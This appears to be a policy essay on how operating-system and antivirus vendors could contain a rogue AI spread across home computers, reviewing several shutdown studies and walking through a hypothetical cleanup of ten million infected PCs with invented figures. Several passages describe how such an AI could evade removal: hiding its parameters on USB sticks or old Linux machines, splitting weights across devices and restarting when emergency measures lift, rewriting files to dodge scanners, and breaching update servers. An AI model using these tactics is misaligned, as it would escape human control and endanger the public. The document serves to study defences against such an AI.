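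Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors a halt to advanced AI development, discussed emergency shutdowns in an appendix to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They called shutting down an AI confined to data centers "relatively technically straightforward", but were unsure whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely across personal computers. They suggested research into switching off parts of the power grid, weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and "pervasive cyber weapons".

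They also graded how ready various controls were for use. Controls at data centers got the highest grade, meaning that no technological hurdles remained. Monitoring or restricting consumer computers, such as by limiting sales of gaming graphics cards or requiring some hardware to have built-in monitoring, got the lowest, meaning that there wasn't even a working prototype. They didn't mention operating system vendors, software updates or app stores. The omission is surprising, since vendors already restrict what runs on consumer devices, though not to control AI.

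In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) looked for measures that could work worldwide and that the United States could take alone at short notice. These criteria ruled out cutting power to individual data centers, which Vermeer considered too local, and left three options.

One option is to set off nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Even then, a metal-sided building without windows would reduce the field reaching the computers inside to about a tenth of its strength outside. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

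Another option is to shut down the internet. Twelve organizations run the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If all twelve shut down their servers, most lookups would probably fail after a day. But an AI could store the numerical addresses it needed. An internet shutdown would also prevent vendors from sending malware rules, so any cleanup that depended on those rules would have to come first.

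Vermeer's remaining option is to fight the AI with other AI tools. One type would copy itself onto infected computers and use up their processing power, and another would hunt for the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer thought these tools were more likely to work than the other options but highly speculative, and warned that people might lose control of them too. Vermeer didn't consider Microsoft's and Apple's scanners, which already delete unwanted programs on computers around the world. Both companies are American, so their scanners seem to meet Vermeer's criteria at least as well as the AI tools do.

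Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposed containing a rogue AI first and eliminating it afterwards. Containment would target five things an AI needs to operate globally: data centers, networks, robots, factories and power. Gruetzemacher warned that shutting down data centers or networks could miss a sophisticated AI if it had spread to "consumer systems not easily targeted" by such measures. Options for eliminating what was left included AI tools like Vermeer's or, at the extreme, replacing the computers and network equipment. None of these options involves the vendors.

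Barnett's 2026 paper suggested that internet providers could look for patterns of data transfer that might reveal people training an AI across many small sites, but it didn't discuss the companies whose software runs on the computers at those sites. This may be because the researchers were writing for governments and looked mainly at what governments can control directly.

Officials are most likely to use vendors' powers in a crisis if they already know about them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND has run four times, in which participants played a committee of the US National Security Council that had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A similar exercise could include someone from Microsoft who knew how quickly the company could write a rule and what it would refuse to do without legal protection.

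### The case for relying on vendors

Vermeer's hunter AI would have to break into every infected computer before it could delete anything. Defender is already on most Windows PCs, with the owner's consent and more privileges than ordinary programs. Microsoft also has long experience deleting things from other people's machines and knows from its own mistakes what can go wrong.

Microsoft could also use its scanner to search for a rogue AI without deleting it. Barnett and colleagues thought finding out which hardware one was running on could be "effectively impossible", but if Microsoft had a sample of the AI, it could send out a rule that only reported matches and get a rough count within hours. Even a bad mistake with such a rule would do far less damage than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown.

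Large models would be especially vulnerable to a cleanup. A model whose parameters take up a terabyte needs at least 32 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. Suppose an AI had a million infected gaming PCs with one such card each, and ran one copy of the model on each group of 32. If vendors cleaned 69 percent of the PCs at random, practically every copy would stop, because the chance that a given group would lose none of its PCs is 0.31 to the power of 32, which is less than one in a quadrillion.

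But the interruption might be short. The remaining 310,000 PCs could form almost 9,700 new groups, compared with 31,250 before the cleanup. The AI would then have 31 percent of its original capacity, the same share as if each copy needed only one PC. Still, a large AI that loses all its running copies for even an hour may be unable to respond while vendors prepare their next rule.

The main weakness in this case is that every search depends on someone knowing what to look for. Microsoft's count would also miss copies that had changed their files or interfered with Defender, and those would probably be the most capable ones.

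### The case against relying on them

An AI can choose where to put its copies, and only one needs to survive. It could leave its parameters where no vendor would find them, such as on an old Linux computer, a home storage drive or a USB stick that nobody has plugged in for a year.

Gruetzemacher describes how an AI might prepare for this by splitting its parameters among many people's devices and leaving behind a small program that monitors the news. When the program finds reports that the authorities are relaxing their emergency measures, it reassembles the parameters and restarts the AI. If the authorities lifted the measures too early, people would therefore face the same AI again, and it would have learned from its failed attempt.

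If the AI also broke into a vendor's update servers, the vendor might have to suspend updates until it could trust those servers again.

These are good reasons not to depend on vendors alone, but data center operators can't guarantee that every copy is gone either. A copy on a USB stick does nothing until someone or something runs it on a computer with enough memory and processing power. Vendors could make such computers scarcer even if they couldn't find the stick.

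Vendors can also keep their measures in place for much longer than a government can keep the power off. A malware rule can stay on every PC for years with almost no disruption to the owners, but cities can't go without electricity for months while investigators look for dormant copies. If an old copy became active again with the same program files, Defender could delete it within minutes, though this wouldn't work if the copy had rewritten those files before going dormant.

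The usefulness of vendors would also depend on the size of the model. A terabyte-sized model runs best on closely connected chips, which are mostly in data centers. When separate homes share the work, each token has to pass through the whole group. If each of 32 steps between homes took 20 milliseconds, a single task could run at no more than about 1.6 tokens per second, although the group could work on several tasks at once. A 16-gigabyte model fits on one good home PC, so data center operators can do little about it and vendors matter much more. Neither vendors nor data center operators have much control over mid-sized machines, such as a Linux server with eight graphics cards in an office.

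### Ten million infected home computers

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday in New York, a security company tells Microsoft and Apple that it has found the same AI on home computers in several countries. The AI has spread to ten million computers: 8.5 million Windows PCs, 900,000 Macs and 600,000 Linux machines. It uses a 16-gigabyte open-weight model, a popular runner and a harness that the AI wrote itself. The infection and cleanup figures in this example are invented, and the scenario is fairly favorable to the vendors because someone has already found the AI and obtained a sample.

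#### The first day

By 1 p.m., analysts have a rule that matches the harness but leaves out the runner and the model, because many people use both lawfully. Microsoft sends the rule to 1 percent of Windows devices, about 16 million, and sets it to report matches without deleting anything. By 2 p.m., 50,000 PCs have reported a match and none has crashed. That suggests at least five million infections across all Windows devices, and probably many more, because some PCs are off.

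Microsoft and Apple start deleting the harness at 3 p.m. They agreed on a time because, if Microsoft went first, the copies on Macs might detect that the Windows copies were disappearing and change their files. Most online PCs get the Defender rule within minutes. Macs take longer because they usually check for new malware rules only about once a day.

It is still night in much of Asia, and many home PCs are off. When an owner switches one on in the morning, the AI and Defender both go online. If Defender gets the new rule first, it deletes the harness. If the AI first receives a warning from another copy, it may have time to change the harness.

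Google doesn't supply the operating system on any of these computers, but it can use Play Protect to search Android phones for apps that relay the AI's messages. It can also make Chrome warn people about websites that the AI uses to trick them into installing it. Google and Microsoft both run large cloud businesses, so they can close any accounts the AI has opened there by Monday evening.

#### The first week

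On Wednesday, many of the surviving copies switch to a new harness. Microsoft and Apple need another sample and another rule, and they release the new rule on Thursday. The AI changes its files again on Saturday. Each rule removes fewer copies than the one before, because the easiest copies to find are already gone.

Meanwhile, Microsoft's engineers find the flaw in Windows that let the AI in. They test a fix for two days and release it as an emergency update. Most connected PCs install it over the weekend, but those with updates paused don't get it yet. Apple fixes a similar flaw in macOS, although Mac owners can refuse the update. Linux distributors publish their own fixes. These stop new infections on the computers that install them but don't remove the AI from computers it already occupies.

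#### The first month

Microsoft's next monthly update includes the fix and a new version of its Malicious Software Removal Tool, which also runs on PCs that use another company's antivirus instead of Defender. PCs whose owners have paused updates for the full five weeks still have to wait for the update. Windows 10 PCs outside the extended support program don't get the fix, so the AI can return after Defender deletes it.

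The table shows how many computers would still have the AI if it infected no new ones. It assumes that Microsoft has cleaned 60 percent of the infected Windows PCs after a day, 75 percent after a week and 85 percent after a month. For Macs, the assumed shares are 25, 60 and 80 percent. The table also assumes that Linux owners have cleaned none of their infected machines after a day, 5 percent after a week and 15 percent after a month.

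| Time | Windows | Mac | Linux | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8,500,000 | 900,000 | 600,000 | 10,000,000 |
| After a day | 3,400,000 | 675,000 | 600,000 | 4,675,000 |
| After a week | 2,125,000 | 360,000 | 570,000 | 3,055,000 |
| After a month | 1,275,000 | 180,000 | 510,000 | 1,965,000 |

The vendors clean about 5.3 million computers on the first day but only about 2.6 million in the rest of the month. The share of infected machines that run Linux rises from 6 percent to 26 percent. If those machines have better graphics cards than the average infected PC, they provide more than 26 percent of the AI's remaining computing power.

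In reality the AI would keep spreading. If every 100 infected computers infected 20 more each week, as in the earlier model of an outbreak, the remaining 1,965,000 would infect 393,000 others the next week, though Microsoft's update would reduce that number by blocking some of the attacks.

After a month, Microsoft might consider blocking the runner itself, or the graphics drivers that let the model run quickly. Either would interfere with many people's lawful work without affecting the 510,000 Linux computers. To reach those, the authorities would probably have to ask internet providers for help. A provider may be able to tell that a household's connection carries the AI's traffic, but usually can't tell which computer is sending it.
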